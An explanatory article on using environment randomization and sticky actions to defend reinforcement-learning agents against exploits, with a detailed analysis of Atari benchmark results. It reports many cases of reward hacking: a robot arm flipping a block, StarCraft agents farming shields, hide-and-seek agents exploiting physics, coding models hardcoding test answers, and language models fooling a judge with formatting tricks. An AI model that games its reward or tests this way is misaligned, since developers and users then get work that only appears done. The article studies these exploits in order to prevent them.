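# Environment randomization and action noise as defenses against exploits

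## Exploits, policies and the places where randomness enters

Environment randomization varies the world in which an artificial agent learns, so that no two attempts at a task are quite alike. Action noise is a narrower version in which the environment sometimes carries out a different action from the one the agent chose. Engineers use both for several reasons, including defense against exploits. Agents that learn by trial and error sometimes find a glitch or loophole that earns a high score without doing the task, and some of these exploits depend on exact timing or position. Randomness should stop such exploits from working reliably, which would make doing the task the agent's best option.

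### Learning by trial and error

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program improves through repeated attempts, each given a numerical score. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of anecdotes about surprising machine behavior, illustrates it with a home-cleaning robot that learns to put away a mug. The program that controls the robot is the agent, and the kitchen and its contents are the environment. At each step, the agent receives an observation, such as a camera image, and chooses an action, such as closing the gripper. The environment changes in response and returns a reward, a number that is positive when the mug gets closer to the sink and negative when it breaks. The policy is the rule the agent uses to choose its next action from what it observes. An episode is one attempt, which starts with the mug on the table and ends with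 it in the sink or broken, after which everything resets. Over many episodes, the learning algorithm adjusts the policy to increase the total reward.

A real robot would break many mugs this way, so it does much of its learning in a simulator, a program that computes what the arm and the mug would do. Simulation is faster and cheaper than hardware but never exact. Muratore, Ramos and colleagues (2021), in *Robot Learning from Randomized Simulations*, trace the errors to physical effects that the simulator omits, wrong estimates of quantities such as friction, and the division of continuous time into steps. The resulting difference between the simulator and the physical world is called the reality gap, and it can make behavior that succeeds in simulation fail on a real robot.

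At step t, the environment is in state sₜ, and the policy receives an observation oₜ and uses it to pick an action aₜ. The environment then moves to a new state drawn from a probability distribution P(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ; ξ), where ξ stands for the properties of the world, such as masses and friction. The goal of training is to find the policy with the highest expected return, J = E[Σ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ)], where r is the reward and γ is a discount factor, usually a little below 1, that gives later rewards less weight. If each state and action allow only one next state, the environment is deterministic, and the same actions from the same starting state always produce the same episode.

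### What counts as an exploit

An exploit is a way of scoring highly without accomplishing the task the designers intended. In *Specification gaming*, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) compare it to a student who gets a good mark by copying a classmate's homework but learns nothing. They also describe a simulated arm that had to stack a red Lego block on a blue one and was rewarded based on the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm flipped the red block upside down, which raised the bottom face without stacking the blocks. Researchers also call this behavior reward hacking or specification gaming.

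An agent that behaves oddly may have found an exploit, or it may be undertrained. *Q-Learning Lab* (2026), a teaching exercise, shows both cases in a small grid game with pits. When falling into a pit pays +5, an agent may head for the pit only because it has not trained enough to find something better. When the pit pays +20, well above the threshold of about 7.8 at which the best policy changes, jumping into the nearest pit is the best way to score. The learning algorithm found that policy in all ten runs, and only this case is an exploit. The two cases look the same on screen, and *Q-Learning Lab* at first mistook the +5 case for reward hacking too. Likewise, if an agent stops falling into pits after someone changes the game, it may have lost an exploit or simply trained better.

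Dharna and colleagues divide exploits into two groups. An environment flaw is a bug or omission in the game, simulator or test setup that lets an agent reach the stated goal by unintended means. A reward loophole is a gap between what the score rewards and what the designers want, and it remains even when the environment works as built. The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, a set of small battles in the video game StarCraft II, produced one of each. Its designers rewarded agents for damaging enemy units, some of which have shields that grow back. The agents let the shields recover, shot them down again and repeated the cycle instead of winning. This was a reward loophole, because the game was working as built. In other experiments, without the extra rewards for damage, the agents ran out of the area in which the training software controlled their units. StarCraft's built-in computer player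 then took over and fought the battle for them. This was an environment flaw, because the fault lay in the software around the game and not in the decision to reward winning.

Dharna and colleagues call the boundary between the groups "necessarily fuzzy" because the reward and the environment together define the task. A case's classification therefore depends partly on which repair its designers chose. The StarCraft designers fixed the second problem by changing what happened at the edge of the battlefield. Dharna and colleagues write that the case would have gone into the other group if the designers had instead deducted points for leaving the battlefield. A hide-and-seek experiment is even harder to classify. Its simulated playground at first had no edges, and the hiding team learned to pick up a wall and run away behind it forever. The developers made both kinds of repair, enclosing the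 playground and adding a penalty for going outside it.

The same division applies to language models that write software. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) describes tasks in which a model receives an old copy of a public code project and a bug report, and earns its reward when hidden tests pass. Leaving the project's later history in the copy by mistake is an environment flaw, because the model can look up the fix that human programmers eventually made. A model that writes code to recognize the test inputs and return the expected answers is using a reward loophole, since passing the tests only approximates fixing the bug.

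For a defense based on noise, whether an exploit is brittle or robust matters more than which group it belongs to. A brittle exploit loses its reward when timing, inputs or conditions change slightly, while a robust exploit keeps most of it. Hide-and-seek has examples of both. The hiders also learned to push a ramp into a corner at just the right angle, so that it passed through the wall and out of the seekers' reach. A small error in the angle would presumably spoil that trick, but running away across an endless plain needs no precision. Both exploits rely on environment flaws, so knowing that an exploit rests on a bug is not enough to tell whether noise will hurt it.

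### Replaying and reacting

An open-loop policy replays a fixed sequence of actions, while a closed-loop policy reacts to what it observes. With an open-loop policy, the kitchen robot would make the same arm movement every time and miss a mug that stood five centimeters to the left. With a closed-loop policy, it would look for the mug first. The Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory (2026) explain in *Physical AI* that open-loop control suits situations that repeat closely enough, but cannot correct an error that shows up only after the movement has begun.

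In a deterministic environment that always starts the same way, the same actions always produce the same result, so an agent never needs to correct course. The standard collection of Atari games for testing agents was long like this. Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017) point out in *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* that an agent could score well by memorizing a list of joystick moves and ignoring the screen, and they used a program called the Brute to prove it.

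An open-loop policy can, however, be less fragile than one that reacts to its sensors. In *An Open-Loop Baseline for Reinforcement Learning Locomotion Tasks*, Raffin, Sigaud and colleagues (2023) made simulated robots walk by driving each joint in a fixed rhythm that could be computed in advance. These gaits use no sensors, so sensor errors had no effect on them, although random pushes did degrade them. Policies from SAC, a widely used reinforcement-learning algorithm, relied on sensors, and their performance fell quickly when the researchers added noise to just one. The SAC policy moved a four-legged robot at 0.81 meters per second in simulation but at 0.04 on the real robot, while the fixed rhythm slowed from 0.55 to 0.36. Which policy is more fragile therefore depends on the kind of disturbance. The Shanghai team describe the distinction between open-loop and closed-loop control as a spectrum,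 because many machines run a preplanned motion inside a slower loop of correction.

### Five places to disturb a game

In a simple hypothetical video game, an agent has to get from the left side of a room to a door on the right, and a wall in between forces a long detour. The game runs at 60 frames per second, and in each frame the agent can step left, step right, jump or wait. Reaching the door earns 100 points, minus a small penalty for time taken. Because of a programming mistake, the agent passes through the wall if it jumps in the exact frame in which it touches it.

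The designers could begin by varying the starting state, placing the figure at a random distance from the wall. This changes where an episode begins, but everything after that is as predictable as before. A memorized list of moves now fails, but an agent that watches the figure approach the wall can still jump in the right frame. Machado and colleagues make the same objection to random starts in Atari games, where a perfectly timed sequence can still trigger a bug.

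They could instead add random error to the observations, so that the figure appears a few pixels from its true position. Observation noise changes what the agent sees but not the room, the wall or the effect of each button. It therefore hinders an agent that relies on what it sees but not one that replays a memorized list of button presses, which is the reverse of the effect of random starts.

Noise can also enter between the agent's choice of action and its execution, so that the agent presses "jump" and the game occasionally does something else. *Robust Gymnasium* (2025), a software suite for testing agents under disturbance, calls the component that adds this noise an action-disruptor. It disturbs the agent's actions but leaves the screen image accurate and the game's rules unchanged. The best-known form in Atari research is sticky actions, where the game sometimes repeats the previously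 executed action instead of carrying out the new one.

A fourth option is to change the parameters of the world (ξ in the notation above), such as gravity, the grip of the floor or the thickness of the wall. This changes how the world responds to an action without interfering with the agent's view or its control of the buttons. Domain randomization means training across many versions of a simulator whose physics or appearance are drawn at random. Robotics researchers often use the term more broadly, and Muratore and colleagues also include noise on observations and actions.

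Finally, the designers can reduce the precision of control, for instance by letting the agent decide only once every four frames. This limits how precisely and quickly the agent can set its actions without changing the world, and it need not involve randomness. If the figure touches the wall between two decisions, the agent cannot begin a jump in that frame, but if the contact coincides with a decision, the trick works every time. Atari researchers have long made agents hold each action for four or five frames, but they did so to simplify and speed up learning.

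Other authors classify these sources of randomness slightly differently. *OmniPiano* (2026), a set of piano-playing tasks for simulated robot hands, groups the hands' initial pose with gravity and friction as environment conditions, and classes disturbances of observations and actions separately, as signal errors. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *RobustRLlib*, a software library for comparing training methods, treat delays as a separate source of disruption. Both also allow noise on the reward, which corrupts the score but leaves the exploitable flaw in the environment unchanged.

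### Noise in training and noise in testing

A disturbance has different effects during training and testing. During training, it changes what the agent learns, because the algorithm now optimizes the average return over all the disturbances. When parameters are drawn at random, for example, the algorithm maximizes the average of J over the possible values of ξ. During testing, the policy is fixed, so noise can only reveal what the agent has already learned and cannot remove an exploit.

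Machado and colleagues reproduce a comparison by Matthew Hausknecht and Peter Stone that separates the two. It covers two versions of one learning method across 61 Atari games, one trained in deterministic games and the other in games with random disturbances. When the test games contained mild noise, the version trained in deterministic games did much worse. The version trained with noise held up better, but scored lower when the test games were deterministic.

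Agents may learn something from noise that their designers did not intend. Raffin and colleagues trained a second set of SAC policies with noise on one sensor, and these policies learned to ignore that sensor. This was harmless because the robots could walk without it, and the original policies had come to depend on it unnecessarily. But learning to ignore a noisy sensor is narrower than learning to act carefully in general.

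Larger comparisons suggest that training can make policies more robust, but only to a limited extent. Chen and colleagues trained agents with 20 algorithms, froze the policies and tested them all under the same disturbances. Both ordinary methods and those designed for robustness scored lower as the disturbances became more severe. On a common scale, the robust methods led by 10.3 points under the mildest disturbances and by 5.1 under the most severe. A method designed for one type of disturbance was not always the best against it. One method that trains against tampering with observations also scored highest when the testers disturbed actions.

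### Three aims

Much of the evidence about noise comes from research that was not trying to stop exploits. Machado and colleagues wanted to distinguish agents that respond to the game from agents that replay a memorized list of actions. Muratore and colleagues review methods for transferring policies from simulation to reality, where variation keeps the learner from overfitting to one simulator. They trace the idea to 1995, when Nick Jakobi and colleagues added noise to a simulated robot's sensors and motors during training and then moved the controller to a real robot. Preventing exploits is a third aim, and its test is whether the agent does what its designers wanted.

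A policy that avoids memorization, transfers to the real world or earns its reward as intended may still fail at the other two. Dharna and colleagues note that a cleaning robot rewarded for reducing visible clutter might hide things in the wrong cabinets and under tables. Such a robot need not have memorized anything, since it can look for clutter and respond to what it finds. It may also transfer well, because hiding things reduces visible clutter in real rooms as well as simulated ones. It would then pass tests for memorization and transfer while gaming its reward in both settings. Conversely, a robot trained in a simulator with too little friction may send commands too weak to move its real joints, which is a failure of transfer without gaming. Memorization can also occur without gaming, as when a memorized list of moves plays a game the way its makers intended.

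A result about memorization or transfer is at best indirect evidence about gaming. When an environment becomes less predictable, an exploit may stop earning reward, and the agent may learn the intended task instead. The agent may also find a different exploit that works despite the noise, or exploit the noise itself. Which of these happens, and why?

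## Why noise should remove a brittle exploit

The idea that noise will push an agent from a brittle exploit back to the intended task depends on several assumptions, any one of which can fail while the others hold.

### Measuring brittleness

An exploit is brittle or robust only in relation to a particular disturbance. For example, jumping through the faulty wall is brittle to button presses that sometimes do nothing, but robust to random starting positions if the agent watches the wall.

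Brittleness is a matter of degree. Let J₀ be the average score of an exploiting policy in the undisturbed environment, and J₁ its average score under a given disturbance. If failed attempts earn nothing, the ratio J₁/J₀ is the share of its score that the exploit keeps. The exploit is brittle to that disturbance when the share is near 0 and robust to it when the share is near 1. For example, an exploit that needs 20 exactly timed button changes keeps 82% of its score if each change independently goes wrong 1% of the time, 36% if the error rate is 5%, and 0.3% if it is 25%.

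Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Perturbation Robust Policies for LLM Agents with Stable Optimization*, give a fuller definition for agents built on language models. For chosen values of δ, ε and β, a policy is robust if, under random disturbances no larger than δ, its return has at most probability β of falling more than ε below its average disturbed return. This baseline does not suit exploits, because a policy that every disturbance ruined equally would never fall below its own average and so would count as robust. Showing that an exploit is brittle requires comparing its scores with and without disturbances.

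Wang and colleagues study disturbances to the policy itself, such as deleting parts of the neural network. Such pruning usually does little harm when a model answers single questions. But deleting 20% of the channels in one type of layer nearly wiped out an agent's performance on WebShop, a simulated shopping website where one wrong step can spoil everything after it. The size of a disturbance is therefore a poor guide to the damage unless the task is known.

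### The argument in six premises

The case for noise as a defense against a particular exploit has five premises:

1. The exploit needs exact inputs, or conditions that recur exactly.
2. The noise disturbs those inputs or conditions.
3. Failed attempts are costly, even allowing for retries.
4. The intended behavior loses less to the noise than the exploit does, and ends up earning more.
5. The learning algorithm finds the policy that earns more.

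If all five hold, the agent drops this exploit. It may still go on gaming its score in some other way, so the conclusion that gaming ends needs one more premise:

6. No robust exploit pays more than the intended behavior.

If a robust exploit does pay more, the likely result is displacement, in which the agent swaps the brittle exploit for the robust one.

The premise about exactness may not hold, because an exploit can look more exact than it is. A deterministic game never penalizes an agent for relying on one particular frame, so the agent may have learned an exactly timed version of a trick that would also work a frame later. Training with noise could then lead it to the version with looser timing.

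Noise can also fail to change the inputs an exploit depends on. Sticky actions, which sometimes repeat the last executed action, don't disrupt an exploit that consists of holding down one button. An agent that reacts to the screen may also be able to reduce the effect of the noise. Machado and colleagues give an example from Q\*bert, an Atari game in which a character hops around a pyramid. The agent can let go of the joystick before the character lands on an edge, so that a repeated move is unlikely to carry the character over. An agent in the middle of an exploit could similarly abandon a mistimed attempt before it does any harm.

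### The odds of a timed exploit

Suppose sticky actions are used with ς = 0.25, so that a new action takes effect on time with probability 0.75. A repeated action makes no difference while the agent is holding the same button, so only changes of action matter. An exploit that needs m changes, each in an exact frame, succeeds with probability 0.75ᵐ.

Suppose the exploit pays 1,000,000 points, a failed attempt pays nothing and honest play pays 20,000. The exploit is the better choice if it succeeds more than 2% of the time. It succeeds 2.4% of the time with 13 changes and 1.8% with 14, so honest play is better with 14 or more changes. The last two columns below show what happens if each change can also come one frame late.

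| Timed changes | Success, exact timing | Average points | Success, one frame of slack | Average points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 24% | 237,000 | 72% | 724,000 |
| 10 | 5.6% | 56,000 | 52% | 524,000 |
| 14 | 1.8% | 18,000 | 41% | 405,000 |
| 20 | 0.3% | 3,000 | 28% | 275,000 |

An exploit can be worth attempting even if it nearly always fails. With 10 exact changes, it fails on 94% of attempts but still earns almost three times as much as honest play on average. Real games can offer this kind of gamble too. For example, Q\*bert has a bug that agents can exploit with a perfectly timed sequence of actions.

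One frame of slack changes the result so much because a change then fails only if the game repeats the old action twice in a row. This happens with probability 0.25², or about 6%, so each change succeeds with probability 0.9375. The 20-change exploit then works 28% of the time, and honest play becomes the better choice only when the exploit needs 61 changes. With three frames of slack, the 20-change exploit works 92% of the time.

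The score after a failed attempt matters as much as the probability of success. If the exploit scores E, a failed attempt scores F and honest play scores H, the exploit breaks even with honest play at a success probability of (H − F)/(E − F). If a failed attempt loses 20,000 points, break-even rises from 2% to 3.9%, and 12 changes are enough to make the exploit worse than honest play on average. But if the agent can fail, return to honest play and still collect its full 20,000 points, then F equals H and break-even falls to zero, so any chance of success makes the exploit worth trying.

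Retries have a similar effect. The chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, where p is the chance of success in each. For the exploit with 20 exact changes, p is about 0.003, so an agent that makes a thousand attempts without penalty has about a 96% chance of succeeding at least once. On average, it needs about 315 attempts to succeed. With unlimited attempts, the exploit beats honest play unless the penalty for each attempt is at least roughly 3,100 points.

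Either slack or easy retries can therefore defeat the defense, even when noise ruins almost every attempt at exact timing. Designers could add more noise, but that would also make honest play harder.

### When the intended behavior is the fragile one

These calculations kept the value of honest play at 20,000 despite the noise, which is sometimes close to the truth. Machado and colleagues report that in the Atari game Asterix, a memorizing program called the Brute averaged 6,909 points without sticky actions and 308 with them. DQN, a learning algorithm that uses a neural network to choose actions from the screen, fell only from 3,501 to 3,123. Memorization need not involve any exploit, but the comparison shows that noise can hurt an exact sequence of actions far more than ordinary play.

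In other tasks, the behavior the designers want also requires precision. In *When Maximum Entropy Misleads Policy Optimization*, Zhang, Chang and Gao (2025) study maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, which gives the agent a bonus for acting randomly. In their simplest example, the agent first moves to either a good state or a bad one. From the good state, actions in the middle tenth of the available range earn 1 point and all others lose 20. From the bad state, every action loses 1 point. The best plan is to enter the good state and act precisely. SAC, a maximum-entropy algorithm, learned to enter the bad state, where acting randomly loses no more points than acting precisely. PPO, a widely used algorithm that is not based on maximum entropy, learned to enter the good state.

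The same difference appeared with a simulated four-rotor drone. SAC learned to follow a path under simplified physics but always failed under more realistic physics, while PPO succeeded. In these experiments, the harmful randomness came from the bonus in the training objective, but noise in the environment could have a similar effect. In the two-state example, if a precise action goes wrong with probability q, the good state is worth 1 − 21q points on average, which beats the bad state's −1 only if q is below about 9.5%. At q = 25%, the good state is worth −4.25, and even a perfect learner should avoid it. If the good state stood for careful work and the bad state for a sloppy shortcut, adding this noise would cause the gaming it was meant to prevent.

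### Whether training finds the better policy

Even when honest play earns more under noise, the agent has to learn this from noisy scores. In the invented game, if the agent tries the exploit that needs 20 exact changes 20 times, every attempt will usually fail. About 6% of the time, at least one succeeds, and the exploit then looks worth at least 50,000 points. Further training should correct that mistake.

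The designers could also make the opposite mistake and believe the exploit was gone when it still scored more than honest play. With 10 exact changes the exploit is still worth 56,000 points, but an agent that explores at random may never complete it, and so settle for honest play. An agent that explored better could still find it.

Noise can also interfere with learning the task. Bono, Madan and colleagues (2024), in *The Indoor-Training Effect*, altered simplified versions of Pac-Man, Pong and Breakout by adding small random amounts to the probabilities of what happens next. The games could then occasionally jump to situations that the normal rules forbid. The researchers trained some agents in the noisy games and others in the original ones, and tested both groups with the noise on. Across 60 variations of the games, the agents trained without noise scored higher in several cases. The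 agents trained with noise tended to do better where the two groups had explored different combinations of situation and action.

This seems to conflict with Hausknecht and Stone's Atari comparison, in which training with random disturbances made agents better at coping with them. The results may differ because the Atari games were deterministic and rewarded memorization, whereas the ghosts in this version of Pac-Man already moved at random. The extra noise would then have made learning harder without removing any shortcut. Bono and colleagues did not test exploits, but their results show that training under noise does not guarantee the best available policy for that noise.

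### What the theory of robust policies proves

Research on robust reinforcement learning gives some of the premises a mathematical form. Tessler, Efroni and Mannor (2019), in *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control*, consider an agent that loses control with probability α at each step, when an adversary acts in its place. They define the best policy as the one with the highest return against the most damaging adversary:

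π\* = argmax over π of min over π̄ of E[Σ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ)]

Here each action comes from the agent's policy π with probability 1 − α and from the adversary's policy π̄ with probability α. Sticky actions are milder because they repeat the previous action instead of choosing the worst one available. They have no effect while the agent holds one button, whereas the adversary could still ruin an exploit.

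Tessler and colleagues prove that, in a simplified setting without neural networks, their training procedure converges to the best achievable value. This supports the premise that the learner finds the better policy, at least in small problems. But r in the formula is the ordinary reward, so an exploit that earns the highest return against the adversary is the optimal robust policy.

Training agents against an adversary has had mixed results in practice. Tessler and colleagues found that it improved performance even when they tested agents without disturbances. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Adversarial Perturbations in Action Space* (2024) reports that adversarial training lowered returns, although adversaries that adapted during training produced more robust policies than random disturbances did.

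Eysenbach and Levine (2021) prove in *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems* that if an agent trained with a reward for random choices does well on a "pessimistic" version of the original reward, it will also do reasonably well on the original reward across a range of altered environments. This range is wider when the policy is more random. The pessimistic reward is the logarithm of the original reward, divided by the length of the episode, plus a bonus for reaching states where the next step is unpredictable.

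The logarithm greatly raises the success rate that an exploit with a large payoff needs to be worthwhile. To simplify the invented game, we can treat the choice between exploit and honest play as a single decision, ignore the bonuses for randomness and let failure pay 1 point, since the proof requires positive rewards. Failure, honest play and the exploit then pay 1, 20,000 and 1,000,000 points, whose natural logarithms are 0, 9.9 and 13.8. On this scale the exploit must succeed about 72% of the time to be worthwhile, compared with 2% on the ordinary scale. Even an exploit that needs only two exactly timed changes, which succeed together 56% of the time, would fall short of 72%. Ordinary training doesn't penalize gambles in this way, because it maximizes the average score. Eysenbach and Levine stress that maximum-entropy learning is not robust with respect to the reward on which it trains,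 so the guarantee does not carry over to an agent trained on the raw score.

Their experiments also suggest why randomness in the agent's own choices may be a weaker defense than randomness in the environment. In a navigation task, the maximum-entropy agent acted predictably near obstacles that carried a penalty and more randomly after passing them. An agent could presumably do the same with an exploit, acting precisely in the few frames that needed it, but it could not turn off sticky actions for those frames.

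In another task, the agent learned many routes for pushing a puck to a goal, and some of them still worked after the researchers added a barrier. This variety is useful when the goal is the right one, but if an exploit scored well, the same method might learn many ways to carry it out, which would make the exploit harder to remove.

### Whether a robust exploit remains

None of these results rules out a robust exploit that earns more reward than the intended behavior. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, explain how hard it is to rule one out. They call a pair of reward functions hackable if some change of policy raises the return on one while lowering it on the other. Suppose an owner values a clean attic, bedroom and kitchen equally, but rewards a robot only for the attic. The robot scores higher by cleaning only the attic than by cleaning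 only the bedroom and kitchen, although the owner would prefer the two clean rooms.

Skalse and colleagues prove that when agents can choose among all policies, including those that mix actions at random, an imperfect reward is hackable unless it ranks all policies the same way as the true reward or one of the two rewards gives every policy the same return. The theorem holds for any transition probabilities in a finite environment, so adding noise to the environment does not make such a reward unhackable. But the theorem shows only that the two rewards disagree about some pair of policies. The disagreement may be small, and the policy with the highest score may still be the intended one.

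*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) extends this reasoning to flaws in the environment. It calls two versions of an environment exploitable if one policy beats another in the first version and loses to it in the second. For large sets of policies this is again nearly unavoidable. The two versions could be a game as its designers built it and the game they meant to build. Adding noise to the built game would change how policies rank in it, but there is no general reason to expect the new rankings to match those in the intended game.

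The closest experimental parallel comes from language models. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) argue in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that reward hacking often sits on a sharp peak, where a small change in the answer causes a large drop in the score. Their method adds a penalty that steers training toward flatter regions, where small changes to the model's parameters make little difference.

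They tested the new penalty on school math problems, with a second language model as the judge. Without any safeguard, training produced answers full of brackets and new HTML tags that fooled the judge, and a 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy fell from 37.5% to 1.9%. With the new penalty, accuracy rose to 67.8%, compared with 55.5% for the standard method of penalizing a model for moving too far from its starting point. This supports the idea that favoring robust policies can remove a brittle exploit and improve the intended behavior, although the method works on the model's parameters and adds no noise to the environment.

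Ackermann and colleagues also warn that their method could itself cause reward hacking. If the judge gave high scores to a wide range of similar wrong answers, the peak would be flat as well as incorrect, and the penalty could steer the model toward it. They did not see this in their experiments.

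## Sticky actions and the change to the Atari benchmark

Researchers test learning agents on Atari games in the Arcade Learning Environment (ALE), which Marc Bellemare and colleagues introduced in 2013. ALE lets a program see the screen, move the joystick and read the score in dozens of games for the Atari 2600 console. The games ran identically every time until researchers added noise. Scores from before and after the change show how such noise affects agents that rely on exact repetition.

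### Why every game was the same

The Atari 2600 had no source of true randomness, so game programmers imitated it. Hausknecht and Stone (2015), in *The Impact of Determinism on Learning Atari 2600 Games*, explain that many games used a linear feedback shift register, which turns one number into the next by a fixed rule. The output looked random, but the first number was stored on the cartridge, so the sequence was always the same. To vary the numbers a player encountered, programmers advanced the register once per frame, even on the title screen. Human players take a slightly different amount of time to start each game, so they enter the sequence at a different point. River Raid used these numbers to make enemies less predictable, and Adventure used them for a bat that stole and hid objects.

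A computer program can start Adventure on the same frame every time, and the bat then steals the same objects at the same moments. Resetting a game can leave different values in its timers and memory, but according to Machado and colleagues, the ALE contains code that guarantees a single starting configuration. Identical starts made experiments easy to repeat but removed the variation that human players had always supplied.

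### How the Brute worked

The Brute shows how far an agent can get by repetition alone. It records all its episodes in a tree. The root is the start of the game, each branch is an action, and each node is the full history of actions and screens up to that point. In a deterministic game, an action taken at a given node always has the same result, so the Brute needs to try it there only once.

After each episode, it works backward from the last node to the root and updates the value of every action on the path. In a deterministic game without discounting, the rule is:

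q̂(h, a) = r + max over b of q̂(h′, b)

Here h is the history so far, r is the reward for action a, and h′ is the history that results. Untried actions have a value of minus infinity. The value q̂ is a lower bound on what the agent can earn from that point, because the agent can always replay the actions that earned that value.

In the next episode, the Brute follows the highest values from the root, which amounts to replaying its best run with an occasional random move. If a random move late in a 300-point run leads to 350 points, the Brute replays the 350-point run from then on. It makes random moves less often at nodes it has visited many times, so it soon settles on an opening and does more of its searching later in the game.

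Bellemare and colleagues reported in 2015 that the Brute outscored the best learning method of the time on 45 of 55 games. Machado and colleagues, who cite that figure, used a different evaluation protocol to compare the Brute with two learning methods in five deterministic games. It came first in two and last in three. In Freeway, it scored 1.1 points and the others scored about 32. Memorization therefore worked well in some deterministic games and poorly in others.

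### How sticky actions work

Machado and colleagues wanted a form of noise that was easy to add from outside the game and would not make the task harder for agents that did not depend on determinism. They also wanted the executed action to depend only on the agent's current choice and the action executed just before. If aₜ is the action the agent chooses at time t and Aₜ is the one the game receives, the rule for sticky actions is:

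Aₜ = aₜ with probability 1 − ς

Aₜ = Aₜ₋₁ with probability ς

When an agent switches to a new action and keeps choosing it, the old action continues for k extra frames with probability ςᵏ(1 − ς). At ς = 0.25, the new action starts on time 75% of the time, one frame late about 19% of the time and two frames late about 5% of the time. The average delay is a third of a frame. Machado and colleagues print the formula as (1 − ς)ᵏς, which swaps the two probabilities and contradicts their definition. The swapped version would give an average delay of three frames.

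According to the Farama Foundation's *Environment Specifications*, part of the ALE's documentation, the value 0.25 was chosen because it was the highest at which human play-testers could not detect lag in the controls.

Most Atari agents also use frame skipping, which means they hold each action for several frames. The ALE applies the sticky-action rule separately in each of those frames, so repeats matter only until the new action has gone through. With a frame skip of four, the new action is never executed only if the old one repeats in all four frames, which has a probability of about 0.4%. Usually the new action takes effect, though it may start a frame or two late.

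The same value of ς can produce much more noise if the software applies it once per decision instead of once per frame. Gymnasium, a widely used toolkit for reinforcement learning, has a StickyAction component that can be added to any environment and works this way, according to the Farama Foundation's *Source code for gymnasium.wrappers.stateful_action*. If a researcher added it to a game with a frame skip of four, a setting of 0.25 would override the agent's choice for all four frames a quarter of the time, and the average delay would rise from a third of a frame to one and a third frames.

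### What happened to the scores

Machado and colleagues compared the Brute with DQN and with Sarsa(λ) + Blob-PROST, a simpler learning method that estimates an action's value from hand-designed features of the screen. Each method played five games for 50 million frames, or nearly ten days of continuous play, with ς = 0 and again with ς = 0.25. Its score was the average over its last 100 episodes. They ran 24 trials for the Brute and Blob-PROST but only five for DQN, which needed more expensive hardware.

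| Game | Brute, ς = 0 | Brute, ς = 0.25 | Blob-PROST, ς = 0 | Blob-PROST, ς = 0.25 | DQN, ς = 0 | DQN, ς = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 | 308 | 4,173 | 3,411 | 3,501 | 3,123 |
| Beam Rider | 1,132 | 428 | 2,098 | 1,851 | 4,687 | 4,552 |
| Freeway | 1.1 | 0.0 | 32.1 | 31.8 | 32.2 | 31.6 |
| Seaquest | 621 | 81 | 1,340 | 1,204 | 1,397 | 1,431 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 | 148 | 723 | 583 | 673 | 687 |

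The Brute kept 4% of its score in Asterix, 10% in Space Invaders and 38% in Beam Rider, the most it kept in any game. DQN kept at least 89% in every game and scored slightly higher with noise in two of them, though with five trials those differences could be chance. Blob-PROST lost between 10% and 19% in every game except Freeway. Machado and colleagues describe the Brute as the only method that sticky actions substantially affected, which is a fair summary of the table, although Blob-PROST's scores also fell somewhat.

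The experiment scored each method as it learned, with no separate test phase, so the Brute had 50 million frames in which to adapt to the noise. Its code estimated how often each action led to each outcome. It failed because its tree depends on histories that recur. With sticky actions, a plan with 50 changes of action runs exactly as recorded about once in 1.8 million attempts. Any visible difference leads to a new node with no data, and the Brute can't apply what it learned at similar-looking nodes. DQN generalizes across similar screens, so it can still use what it has learned when a character is one frame behind schedule.

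Machado and colleagues tested DQN and Blob-PROST with sticky actions in 60 games. Performance was lower than in earlier published results only in Breakout, Gopher and Pong. This suggests that the noise mostly left the difficulty unchanged for ordinary learners, as they intended, at least for these two methods.

### Other ways to add noise

Sticky actions came from Hausknecht and Stone's comparison of two agents, one that memorized deterministic games and one that had evolved with random actions 0.5% of the time. The researchers were looking for a disturbance that would lower only the memorizing agent's scores.

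They first tried random starts, in which the agent did nothing for between 0 and 499 steps before play began. This changed the memorizing agent's score in every game except Pitfall, where it scored zero either way, but it also hurt the other agent considerably. Replacing actions at random hurt that agent less, and a rate of 0.5% was enough to disrupt the memorizing agent. Repeating the last action worked best, since it hurt the memorizing agent just as much and hardly affected the other.

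Machado and colleagues write that methods like the Brute still perform well with random starts. The two findings are compatible because Hausknecht and Stone disturbed agents that had finished learning, whereas the Brute keeps learning. If an episode can begin with 0 to 30 idle frames, there are at most 31 starting states, and the Brute can memorize a good run for each. In Freeway, idle frames at the start have no effect. Random starts also don't stop agents from exploiting bugs that require perfect timing.

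Another approach is to start agents from positions that people reached while playing. This gives more varied starts, but someone has to choose the positions, and the choice affects the scores. An agent that takes over late in a game of Pong, for instance, cannot score all 21 points available from the beginning.

Uniformly random actions disturb the whole episode, but they can be harsh in games where one wrong move is fatal, such as Q\*bert. Varying how long each action lasts is milder. *Shielding Atari Games with Bounded Prescience* (2021) describes a version where an action lasts three, four or five frames with equal probability, whereas a sticky action can in principle continue indefinitely. Machado and colleagues object that random frame skips give the agent perfect reaction time, because every action takes effect immediately. An exploit that needs only a single well-timed press would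 therefore still work, although one that needs a long sequence would soon lose its timing.

Some environments vary on their own because the agent and the game run on separate clocks, with unpredictable communication delays between them. This discourages memorization, but the amount of noise depends on the hardware, and a fast enough connection makes the environment deterministic again.

### Memorizing in spite of noise

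The Brute is an extreme case because it cannot transfer anything from one history to another. Neural networks can, which makes their memorization much harder to expose. In *A Study on Overfitting in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Vinyals and colleagues (2018) tested agents in small mazes containing two objects worth +1, two worth −1 and a key worth 0.1 that ended the episode, so the best possible score was 2.1. They trained each agent on a fixed set of 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000 mazes and also tested it on mazes it had never seen.

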